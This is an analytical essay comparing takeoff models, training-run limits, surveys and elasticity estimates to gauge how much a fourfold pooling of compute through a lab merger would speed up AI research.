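*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, also uses research input to drive software and hardware progress, but it models the whole economy. Investment pays for compute, which makes AI more capable. More capable AI takes over more work, which raises output and funds more investment. GATE also makes it costly to expand the stock of chips quickly.

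A merger changes none of the totals in GATE, including chips and researchers, so the model gives a research speed of 1 (no change). Epoch AI offers an optional extension for positive externalities in research, which are benefits to people who didn't pay for it. This extension is the closest GATE comes to representing companies that learn from one another.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute the largest role. In its model, compute spending drives both algorithmic progress and the size of training runs. The paper concludes that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete must grow in proportion to compute.

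If the Jones law leaves out labour and has an exponent of 0.65 on compute, the minister's merger initially makes research 2.5 times as fast. If compute would have grown fourfold a year without the merger, the project's software is about eight months ahead after one year and ten and a half months ahead after two, and the lead slowly approaches one year. Because compute is the only input in this case, the scenario writers' rule eventually holds for software too, and a year's lead in chips becomes a year's lead in software.

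The models' initial research speeds for the same fourfold merger compare as follows.

| Model | Four times the compute | Four times the compute and labour |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 1.5–2.2 | 2.2–2.4 |
| METR | 2.1–3.4 | 3.0–4.0 |
| Davidson, with a penalty of 0.7 | below 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Compute only, with an exponent of 0.65 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| *GATE* | 1 | 1 |

### More researchers or faster ones

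Daniel Kokotajlo has objected to how models use the parallelization penalty. Twice as many researchers may well produce less than twice the progress, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. But he argues that if the same researchers work twice as fast, duplication and coordination problems don't get worse, so the penalty shouldn't apply.

The difference can be large. *AI 2027* defined a superhuman coder partly by comparison with a project that has 30 copies of each of its programmers, all working 30 times as fast. With a penalty of 0.5, the copies multiply progress by about 5.5 and the higher speed by 30, or 164 together. A model that treated all this as 900 times as many programmers would give only 30. (These figures are for coding alone, before any limit from compute.)

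The AI Futures Model avoids part of the problem by expressing the help that programmers get from AI as an equivalent number of extra programmers, and then taking the square root. In those units, a tool that made every programmer twice as fast should count as four times the coding labour, and the square root brings it back to 2. This works only if whoever estimates the help converts it correctly into equivalent programmers. The model's developers also agree that AI labour should ideally have a different penalty from human labour.

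Kokotajlo's point raises the estimate for a merger only slightly. Pooled chips mostly add experiments and copies of AI coders rather than making each copy faster, so the penalty still applies. The objection is stronger for later AI systems that think much faster than people.

### Why the models leave out mergers

The AI Futures Model follows only the leading project. It takes that project's compute and staff as inputs and treats progress as the result of the project's own work. This suits the model's purpose of predicting when an AI system will first reach some milestone. The leader determines that date, and extrapolating one company's growth is easier than modeling five companies reacting to each other.

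Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that each doubling of research input produces about 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It uses this figure to estimate how far AI systems could improve themselves without any additional compute, so it addresses the minister's question even less directly.

To represent a merger in a model of this kind, the user has to raise the leading project's compute by hand, as in the calculations above. This ignores the research that rival labs were already running on the added chips. Some of those labs' findings reached the leader through published papers, released products and staff who changed jobs.

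Suppose there are four equal labs and OpenAI already gets half of the benefit of each rival's experiments. Together with its own experiments, that gives OpenAI the benefit of 2.5 labs' experiments. A merger would raise this to 4, which is 1.6 times as much rather than 4 times. With the weight on compute at 0.63, the AI Futures Model would then give a research speed 1.2 times the speed before the merger, instead of 1.7 times.

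## Which steps of AI research cannot be hurried by adding chips?

In a lab, each idea goes through a series of steps, and extra chips shorten only some of them. Takeoff models instead represent research as a steady flow of effort, in which quadrupling the chips always adds some speed.

### One idea's path to a finished model

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, describes a typical month at a leading lab. Most of the compute goes to one large training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find mistakes in its code. Ideas that work in a small run get larger tests, and the best eventually go into the main run.

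Suppose a researcher has an idea for a better way to select training data. The table follows the idea through these steps.

| Step | What the researcher waits for | Would extra chips shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code and debugging it at tiny scale | Mostly the coding itself | Hardly |
| Small run | Free chips, then the run | Yes |
| Reading the results and choosing the next test | People's thinking and discussion | No |
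| Larger runs | A bigger share of the chips, then the runs | Yes |
| Getting into a main run | The end of the current main run | Only if main runs get shorter or overlap |
| Main training run | The run | Yes, if the run stays the same size |

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that if a lab gave its most valuable team all of its compute instead of 20%, that team would work only about 1.5 times as fast, despite having five times the compute. The team would still have to write code, and while it did, the chips would sit idle or do something less important.

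An idea that takes twelve weeks, with five weeks of waiting for chips and seven weeks of human work, would fit this guess exactly. Five times the chips would cut the five weeks to one, for a total of eight. The general formula is Amdahl's law:

**speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)**

Here p is the share of the time that depends on chips, 42% in this example, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. For the minister's project, k is 4, so the idea takes about eight and a quarter weeks, 1.45 times as fast as before. With unlimited chips it would still take seven weeks. The merged project could also test more ideas at once, which this calculation leaves out.

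The guess dates from April 2025, and AI agents now do much more of the coding. If they had halved the human part to three and a half weeks, the same fourfold increase in chips would make work on the idea go 1.8 times as fast.

*AI 2027*'s account resembles an older argument about crash programmes in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks how one could tell that human-level AI was within reach of such a programme. The paper describes crash programmes as a way to trade money for time. The trade works well when tests give quick results and researchers can try several approaches at once, but badly when they have to solve each problem before starting the next.

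### Updates and batches

A training run is a long series of updates to the model. In each update, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change the model's internal numbers, and make the change. The next update starts from the changed model, so it can't begin until the previous one finishes. Within each update, the calculation goes through the model's layers in order and then back through them.

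Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, derive a minimum duration from this:

**minimum training time = (D / b) × 4 × L × t**

D is the amount of training data and b is the batch size, both in tokens, so D/b is the number of updates. L is the number of blocks of layers in the model. Each block needs two large matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, which gives the factor of 4. The last term, t, is the shortest possible time for one of these multiplications, including communication between chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate it at about 9 microseconds.

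With 100 blocks, one update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, needs 5 million updates, so training would take at least five hours no matter how many chips were used. On 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the same run would take about five weeks. That is far longer than the minimum, but extra chips become much less useful well before the training time falls to five hours.

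The simplest way to use more chips is to make the batches larger, since different chips can process different parts of a batch at the same time. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the model should change, so training needs fewer updates. Past a point called the critical batch size, the estimate is already good enough that more data per update adds little.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives the standard equation for it, which dates from 2018:

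**(K / K_min − 1) × (D / D_min − 1) = 1**

A training run needs K updates and D data to reach a chosen level of performance. K_min and D_min are the smallest possible values of K and D, but a run can't achieve both at once. The critical batch size is D_min / K_min. A run at that batch size uses twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum data.

We can use the equation to see what happens when a project quadruples both the chips and the batch size for the same run, assuming each update takes as long as before.

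| Batch before the merger, relative to the critical size | Speedup from four times the chips | Total computation for the run |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 3.1 times | 1.3 times as much |
| One quarter | 2.5 times | 1.6 times as much |
| Equal | 1.6 times | 2.5 times as much |
| Four times | 1.2 times | 3.4 times as much |

A lab that already trains at the critical batch size would finish only 1.6 times as fast, and more than half of the computation would process data the lab didn't need.

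A known flaw of the equation is that it implies the smallest possible batch is the most efficient. In practice, the best batch size with AdamW, a widely used training method, grows with the amount of data. Schaipp fits a different law to several hundred training runs and finds that the best batch size is 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens. For 20 trillion tokens this gives batches of about 22 million, which would cut the minimum training time above from five hours to just under one. That is a large extrapolation from much smaller models. Schaipp also finds that batch sizes within a roughly fourfold range waste at most 5% of compute, so a lab in the middle of that range could double its batch and nearly halve the length of its run with little waste.

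The number of updates a large run needs depends heavily on how fast the useful batch size grows. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, also found that the useful batch size depends on the amount of data and not on the size of the model, but with a lower exponent of 0.383 for the best batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed even slower growth. If the minister's project quadruples the compute in its main run by doubling both the model and the data, the run needs between 1.35 and 1.6 times as many updates as before, depending on which estimate is right.

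Better training methods can move the limit. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW, works better with large batches, particularly if the batch starts small and grows early in the run. *Seesaw* (2025) looks for the batch-size schedule that minimizes serial time without making the model worse.

When fresh data is scarce, however, a merged project might do better by leaving some of its chips out of a training run. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that when a lab has to train repeatedly on the same text, smaller batches than usual give better models, though they can make the run prohibitively long. Even with a fixed deadline, a small batch on fewer chips sometimes beat a large batch on more chips. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the number of updates, rather than the supply of unique data, may fundamentally limit this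 kind of training.

### Moving data between chips

Splitting a run across more chips also leaves each chip with a smaller piece of every calculation. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. To stay busy, it needs blocks of roughly 900 by 900 numbers or more, so that it can reuse each number many times. With smaller blocks, it spends much of its time waiting for data. The chips also have to exchange results, and dividing the work more finely increases the amount each one sends and receives.

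Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a three-month training run on H100s can reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP before the chips' efficiency drops below 80% of what a single chip achieves. In their model, the largest efficient run grows with the square of its duration, so the shortest time in which a run can be done efficiently grows with the square root of its size.

The table applies this to runs that would take 90 days without a merger. With perfect scaling, four times the chips would cut them to 22.5 days.

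| Size of the run | Shortest efficient length | Efficient speedup from four times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (the largest known in July 2025) | 13 days | 4 times |
| 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 25 days | 3.5 times |
| 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 51 days | 1.8 times |
| 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 90 days | None |

If training compute has grown fourfold a year since July 2025, the largest runs passed the compute in the table's second row in mid-2026 and will reach the third row's in mid-2027. In that case, a merger today could still cut a main run to about a third of its length, but a merger a year from now could do so only by wasting many of its chips. Berg and Ho assumed that a government project could finish a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, but on H100s that run would need about nine months to be efficient.

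These limits are rough, and I expect they are somewhat too strict. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their estimate could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. A hundredfold error in the maximum size of a training run means a tenfold error in its minimum length. Linking all the chips as tightly as those inside one server would raise the limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If critical batch sizes grow as fast as the Chinese company DeepSeek has reported, the limit rises to 3 × 10³³, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that optimistic. Schaipp's newer exponent for this growth is closer to DeepSeek's than to theirs.

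Reinforcement learning has another serial step, because the model has to write out an attempt at a task, one token at a time, before the attempt can be scored. At Dean's ordinary speed of 45 tokens per second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 37 minutes. If a run needs 1,000 updates and each one waits for new attempts, generating them takes 26 days, no matter how many attempts the chips generate in parallel. At Dean's highest speed of 1,350 tokens per second, it takes 21 hours, but each copy of the model then uses far more hardware.

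Larger batches don't necessarily save time either. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that, on fixed hardware, they do so only if the model still learns as much from each attempt and the chips complete more attempts per hour.

### Trial runs before a large run

Before using a new method in its largest run, a lab trains a series of models of increasing size to check whether the improvement holds. Methods that help a small model sometimes do nothing for a large one, or make it worse. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, using smaller runs to predict the full model's performance.

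Extra chips can shorten these trials. Suppose the main run is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and takes 90 days on the whole cluster. A trial one tenth the size also takes 90 days if it gets only a tenth of the chips. Under the square-root relation above, it could finish efficiently in four days with enough chips, and a trial one hundredth the size could finish in a little over one. With enough chips for each, the two trials and the main run would take about 18 days of computing in total. People would still need time between runs to study the results, fix what went wrong and decide whether to continue.

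A merged project would also have to test whether a training run works across the former labs' sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, among the large models trained on several clusters. This makes Dean's doubts about linking OpenAI's sites look less serious, though several clusters can belong to one provider and be close together.

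The required size of experiments may matter more than their duration. A commenter on Greenblatt's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) guessed that labs usually validate new algorithms in runs within a factor of 100 of the final size. Another suggested that research is limited by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, rather than by compute as such.

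If that is right, the minister has to choose between a larger main run and faster research. For example, if a test must be at least a hundredth the size of the main run to be useful, quadrupling the main run also quadruples the minimum compute for a useful test. With four times the experiment compute, the project could then run only as many useful tests as before, whereas it could run four times as many if the main run stayed the same size.

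One reply in the discussion was that a strong version of this view would make all past algorithmic progress irrelevant to much larger models. But some old ideas, such as the transformer, are still in use. A moderate version seems plausible, in which many small-scale findings carry over but labs need larger tests to know which ones.

### Longer runs and longer waits for hardware

Labs have made their training runs larger by training for longer as well as by using more chips. According to Epoch AI, the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, accounting for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that a run longer than about nine months is a mistake, because a lab that started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around 2027. After that,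 labs can enlarge their runs only by adding chips, and a merger would be one way to get them.

Getting chips the ordinary way also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to its lead time, the period between planning a new model and deploying it. Most of this time is spent waiting for hardware rather than doing trial runs. A lab can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five.

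By this estimate, a lab that wanted four times its present compute would face a lead time about seven months longer. Epoch AI also considers smaller effects, down to four months for each tenfold increase, which would make the difference two and a half months. A merger avoids this wait because the chips are already running. But to keep growing fourfold a year afterwards, the merged project would have to place orders four times as large as OpenAI's would have been, and these would probably take longer to fill.

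### The slow-corporation thought experiment

Greenblatt's post compares two imaginary companies that use the same total amount of compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a frontier lab | Like a current lab after rapid hiring |

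SlowCorp has a week and NormalCorp has a year, but both have the same total chip-years, so they would make the same progress if only total compute mattered. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If so, SlowCorp makes at most about a tenth of NormalCorp's progress. This is partly because it has less time, but it also has only a fifth of the staff, none of them above median ability.

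Unlike SlowCorp, the minister's project gets more chips, four times as many, without losing any time. But the guess about SlowCorp can still be used to estimate the project's speedup. The guess is that in one week, with 50 times NormalCorp's chips, SlowCorp makes at most about five weeks of NormalCorp's progress. If speed follows a power of compute, the exponent is 0.42, and fourfold compute makes research 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt allows a factor of about three for the difference in staff numbers, and crediting SlowCorp with all of it raises the exponent to 0.71 and the speedup to 2.7. Both figures are in the range of the takeoff models, though they come from one person's intuition about an extreme case.

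They also leave out most of the limits on training runs. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore any trouble SlowCorp would have running its work in parallel, because the post is about how much faster automated researchers could go. A commenter pointed out that SlowCorp couldn't do a normal large training run, since those take longer than a week. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate, it could fit the largest run of mid-2025 into a week, but only by using its chips inefficiently.

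The same commenter's more basic objection was that labs have adapted their methods to the labour and compute they have. SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s per researcher, compared with NormalCorp's 2,500. If AI research had always worked under SlowCorp's constraints, the commenter argued, large training runs would be far more parallel and might finish in a day, and companies would have automated much more of the routine work of tuning and comparing runs. The commenter still expected progress in that world to be slower than it is now, but much faster than if someone created SlowCorp today.

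Greenblatt partly anticipates this. He grants that a week is unusually short for people, who need time to get started and switch between tasks, and suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks if that seems fairer.

The objection mainly affects how soon a merger's benefit arrives. If the minister pools chips but not staff, compute per researcher rises fourfold at once. That is a far smaller change than SlowCorp's 250-fold difference, and OpenAI has recently coped with a fourfold increase in compute every year, though it had a year to adapt to each increase and was also hiring. The merged project would probably waste some of its new chips at first and use them better after several months.

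### Trammell's ceiling

Takeoff models generally assume that more research input always helps, even if each addition helps less than the last. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right for very large increases. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

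In ordinary production, a company that doubles its inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced hardly more than one team would have. Extra input helps research only if a project can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents, which lets one project use more compute.

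In Trammell's model, effective research input is whichever is smaller: the raw input, or the amount that current parallelization technology can handle. Added to the Jones law, this gives:

**growth rate of S = δ × min(N, P)^λ / S^β**

P is the most research input that a project can use productively at once. When the actual input, N, is below P, the model is the ordinary Jones law. Above P, more input adds nothing until P rises.

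The next table compares the two assumptions using an exponent of 0.4, roughly the effect of compute in the AI Futures Model.

| Research input, relative to today | Speed under a power law | Speed if the ceiling is 3 times today's input | Speed if labs are already at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 1 |

The choice of model matters a great deal for a hundredfold increase in compute, but it matters for the minister's fourfold increase only if the ceiling is close to what labs use now.

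The speedup may level off gradually rather than suddenly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a fixed exponent of three quarters in its calculations, but adds in a note, crediting Trammell, that a growing population of AI researchers would take the most easily divided tasks first. Each further addition would help less than the fixed exponent implies. In that case the minister's project would lose some of its speedup before reaching any ceiling.

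Trammell is mainly interested in whether automated AI research would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which better AI systems improve AI ever faster. The answer depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as effective research input, the usual models are right and the ceiling never matters.
- If it improves faster than the general level of technology but more slowly than research input, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
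- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell thinks that a shortage of research input has usually held back progress more than the ceiling has. The leading labs' recent growth fits this view, since they keep buying chips and presumably find uses for them. But that growth is weaker evidence about a merger, which would add chips before anyone had time to raise the ceiling with better tools for running experiments and coordinating agents.

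A merger would also affect the two parts of Trammell's ceiling differently. The first part is the serial depth of experiments, the chain of calculations inside each run. Only better technology, such as faster chips, can speed up this chain, so pooling the labs' existing chips would not help. The second part is coordination among researchers. Each lab has probably built some coordination tools that the others lack, so sharing them could raise the ceiling a little.

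Nobody knows how high the ceiling is. Trammell suggests measuring it by giving the same research problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and seeing how much progress each group makes in the same time. To learn about a merger, one could keep the number of agents fixed and vary only how many chips they can use for experiments.

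## What do surveys and company data say about the returns to more compute?

The estimate that four times the compute makes research 1.7 times as fast is based partly on researchers' guesses. Most of the evidence suggests that the minister's project would do research 1.2 to 2 times as fast with four times the chips and no extra staff. One interpretation of AI companies' spending suggests no speedup.

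### Polls about ten times more or less compute

In their April 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland reported two informal polls. In one, 185 people on Twitter estimated how much faster their overall research progress would be with ten times as much compute. In the other, six AI safety researchers on Slack estimated this and also how much slower their progress would be with a tenth as much.

| Change in compute | Who answered | Median research speed | Implied speed with four times the compute |
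|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 185 people on Twitter | 1.2–2, near the top of that bracket | 1.1–1.5 |
| Ten times as much | 6 safety researchers | 1.18 (answers from 1.01 to over 1.5) | 1.1 |
| A tenth as much | 6 safety researchers | 0.6 (answers from 0.2 to 1) | 1.4, if a cut can be reversed |
| A tenth as much | Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for frontier labs | 0.4 | 1.7, if a cut can be reversed |

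The last column shows each answer raised to the power of 0.6, because a fourfold increase in compute is 60% of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale. This conversion assumes that research speed is proportional to a power of compute.

Neither group of respondents is much like the staff of a frontier lab. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the safety researchers' work needed less compute than the Twitter respondents' work, which might in turn need less than frontier research, so they lowered the answer of 0.6 to 0.4. The size of this adjustment is a guess, but its direction seems right. In a separate survey of more than 500 American AI researchers, respondents were generally more concerned about talent and data than about compute, except for those who already used a lot of compute and wanted more.

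The AI Futures Model, released eight months later, also uses the slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute as one of its inputs. With the same compute weight as earlier, 0.63, its formula gives 37% of the original speed after such a cut, close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's 40%.

### Reversing an answer about a cut

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered a cut in compute because they were estimating the effect of faster researchers. If everyone at a lab worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, each person would have a thirtieth of the usual compute for each hour's worth of work. They guessed that this would reduce progress per hour's worth of work to 22% of normal, so the lab would move about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22).

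A merger would instead give each researcher more compute per working hour. In the AI Futures Model, the effects of cutting and adding compute are nearly symmetric. A tenfold cut makes research 2.7 times slower, and a tenfold increase makes it 2.5 times faster. According to the Slack answers, a tenfold cut would make the six researchers' work about 1.7 times slower, but a tenfold increase would make it only 1.18 times faster.

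We should expect this because a lab that loses most of its chips has to cancel experiments it thought were worth running, while a lab that gains chips has to find more experiments, mostly ones it had ranked lower or hadn't thought of. Greenblatt makes a similar point about staff in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, where he says that adding and removing workers may not be symmetric because the parallelization penalty can get worse as a company grows.

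If frontier researchers' answers had the same asymmetry between cuts and increases as the Slack answers, a compute cut that slows research to 40% of its original speed would imply that four times the compute makes research only 1.2 times as fast. Simply reversing the cut gives 1.7 times. The size of the asymmetry is very uncertain because there were only six respondents, but reversing an answer about a cut probably overstates what a merger would add at first.

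Survey respondents could also be underestimating the gains from more compute. When asked about having ten times as much, they may imagine doing their current project with more chips, but they might eventually choose a different project that makes better use of them.

### Interviews about 900 times more labour

In March 2024 Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about what would happen if labour, rather than compute, became abundant. The interviewees imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times the research labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough additional chips to run the copies.

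The interviewees first considered a project of their own that had taken at least a month, and then AI progress as a whole. They estimated how quickly the company could make the progress that would normally take three, ten or thirty years. They guessed that progress would be roughly 2 to 20 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the geometric mean at about 5.

Most of the five said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so a merged lab could use the extra chips immediately. But others pointed out that small experiments take more time to code than to run, so more chips would do little to speed those up.

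These guesses give a rough estimate for a merger. If half of normal progress comes from software and labour speeds up only that half, overall progress 5 times as fast requires software progress 9 times as fast. If a 900-fold increase in labour produces that speedup, the exponent on labour is 0.32. If the exponents on labour and compute add up to 1, compute's exponent is 0.68, and four times the compute makes research 2.6 times as fast. With guesses of 2 or 20 instead of 5 for overall progress, four times the compute makes research 3.2 or 1.9 times as fast, respectively.

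This is probably too high, because compute may not be the only reason that 900 times the labour achieves so little. Thirty copies of the same person would duplicate some of each other's work, and some experiments take a long time however many chips are available. A merger wouldn't remove either problem. The interviewees' answers were also inconsistent. When they estimated the separate benefits of abundant labour, such as fewer bugs and better choice of experiments, the combined speedup averaged 14 rather than 5.

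Another small survey suggests that labs are short of good researchers as well as chips. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the *AI 2027* team asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how fast research would go at their company if everyone were as good as the best employee, compared with if everyone were only as good as the median employee. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. Better staff could not make so much difference if compute were almost the only thing holding research back.

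### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from what AI companies actually bought. Their method assumes that a company chooses its mix of chips and staff to get the most research for its money. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, the company should buy more compute per researcher, and the size of its response gives the elasticity:

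**ln(K / L) = constant + σ × ln(w / r)**

K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff. If σ is 2 and the price of compute halves relative to wages, the company uses four times as much compute per staff member. If σ is 0, it uses the same amount of compute per staff member whatever the prices.

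The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements or, where there were none, from job postings and salary sites, and compute prices from cloud rental rates. They had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they estimated each company's training compute from the models it had released and multiplied this by OpenAI's reported ratio of research to training spending in 2024.

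They estimated the elasticity in two ways:

| What researchers need besides labour | Estimated elasticity | Standard error, including uncertainty in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 2.58 | 0.68 |
| Experiments near the size of the largest training run | −0.10 | 0.30 |

The first estimate means that compute and labour replace each other easily, while the second means that they hardly do. The second estimate is negative, which is impossible in this model, but zero is well within its margin of error.

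The two estimates conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, as they would if compute and researchers were good substitutes. But training runs grew so quickly that an experiment at, say, 1% of the size of the largest run became more expensive. Companies kept paying for such experiments instead of replacing them with more staff, which suggests that staff were not a good substitute.

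Whitfill and Wu prefer the second version. They argue that if total compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change the elasticity, but doing so changes it a great deal. They got the same pattern using only recent years or only DeepMind, which has the best wage data.

I would not put much weight on this preference, because Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute by assuming that its ratio to training compute is constant. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the size of its training runs, so this number hardly varies in their data. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Both estimates also assume that companies bought chips in response to prices, but much of the growth in compute may have come from a belief that larger models would be better.

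### Fourfold compute under the two versions

Calculating a research speed from an elasticity requires further assumptions. The table below assumes that compute and labour start with equal weights, research compute quadruples, and staff numbers stay the same. It leaves out any parallelization penalty.

| Version | Research speed if the main training run stays the same size | Research speed if the main run also quadruples |
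|---|---|---|
| Total compute, elasticity 2.58 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Near-frontier experiments, elasticity 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Near-frontier experiments, elasticity 0.5 | 1.6 | 1 |

If total compute is what counts, the minister's researchers can use the new chips in place of additional colleagues. A parallelization penalty of 0.7 would reduce the speedup from 2.3x to 1.8x.

If near-frontier experiments count and the elasticity is zero, the project gains nothing. If the main run also quadruples, the project can run no more useful experiments than before. If the main run stays the same size, the project could run four times as many, but it would not have the staff to design them and study the results. This assumes the lab's chips and staff were in balance before the merger. If researchers were waiting for chips, as the interviewee with the backlog described, research would speed up until staff became the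 limit.

The last row uses an elasticity two standard errors above the second estimate. With that elasticity, a project that kept its main run the same size would speed up by 1.6 times, close to the AI Futures Model's 1.7. Adding the other labs' researchers would help more. If staff also quadrupled and the main run didn't grow, every row would give four times the speed before the parallelization penalty.

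The history of AI research makes the strictest version hard to believe. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, by Davidson, points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it did. A commenter replied that each leading lab may still run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because labs' budgets grew along with their training runs. This weakens Davidson's argument, but it doesn't explain why labs kept hiring researchers if more researchers were useless without more of these experiments.

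### Davidson and Greenblatt on extreme mixes

Davidson was responding to an argument based on manufacturing. Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American factories. If that figure held for AI research, and labour and compute started with equal weights, unlimited labour on a fixed stock of chips could make research only about six times as fast.

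Davidson gave several reasons not to carry this estimate over to AI:

- The ratio of labour to capital in such studies varies by a factor of about two, whereas automated AI research would change it by several orders of magnitude.
- The studies measure the effect of more workers, while AI systems could also be smarter or faster.
- Studies over longer periods find higher elasticities, perhaps because companies need time to develop methods that suit a new mix of inputs.

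Davidson concluded that the elasticity in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

Greenblatt agreed that compute would be a weaker limit than the manufacturing figure implied, but objected to how Davidson had used the formula, which assumes that neither input is already scarce. Greenblatt imagined a company with today's chips and a single slow researcher, Bob. Used there, the formula would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times as fast as Bob, yet today's labs are already much faster than that. The formula is symmetric, so it would also imply that modern chips would hardly help a company with today's staff and one abacus.

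The real history is nearly as extreme. Greenblatt estimates that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while human labour grew by only three or four. If compute and labour had a low elasticity of substitution, labour should have become a severe bottleneck long ago.

Davidson accepted this as an argument against a low elasticity between labour and total compute. He defended the assumption that neither input is scarce today, since labs pay very high salaries for good researchers and those researchers keep asking for more chips. He also thought the argument was weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments instead of total compute. That number had perhaps fallen slightly at the leading labs over the decade, while labour, adjusted for duplication and declining average quality, had perhaps grown tenfold. A change of that size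 could be consistent with a low elasticity.

Greenblatt's other example is closer to a merger. He imagined a company with OpenAI's resources but staffed by aliens who think a tenth as fast as people, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median. He expected this company to be perhaps ten times slower than OpenAI. Davidson noted that on the near-frontier view, the aliens would have more chips than they could use. Davidson found this implausible, because they could still search automatically through many network designs or run every test at full scale. He called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier view, though not a decisive one.

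The minister's researchers would have four times as many chips per person as they are used to, which is a milder version of the aliens' position. If the aliens could find a use for more compute, the researchers could too.

Most of the remaining disagreement matters little for a merger. With equal weights and total compute as the input, quadrupling the chips makes research 1.8 times as fast at the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7 and 2 times as fast at an elasticity of 1. The objection about extrapolating too far is also weaker here, because labs' compute has recently grown about threefold a year, so a fourfold increase is little more than a year's growth. Davidson's point about longer periods is another reason to expect a smaller speedup in the first months than later.

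### Estimates from 2026

In a more recent estimate, reported by Kwa (2026), Greenblatt argues that the speed of AI research could be roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling compute, which Kwa says is the current yearly growth, then multiplies research input by 1.6. Quadrupling it multiplies research input by 1.9, less than the 2.1 to 3.4 in the simpler model that Kwa published through METR five months earlier.

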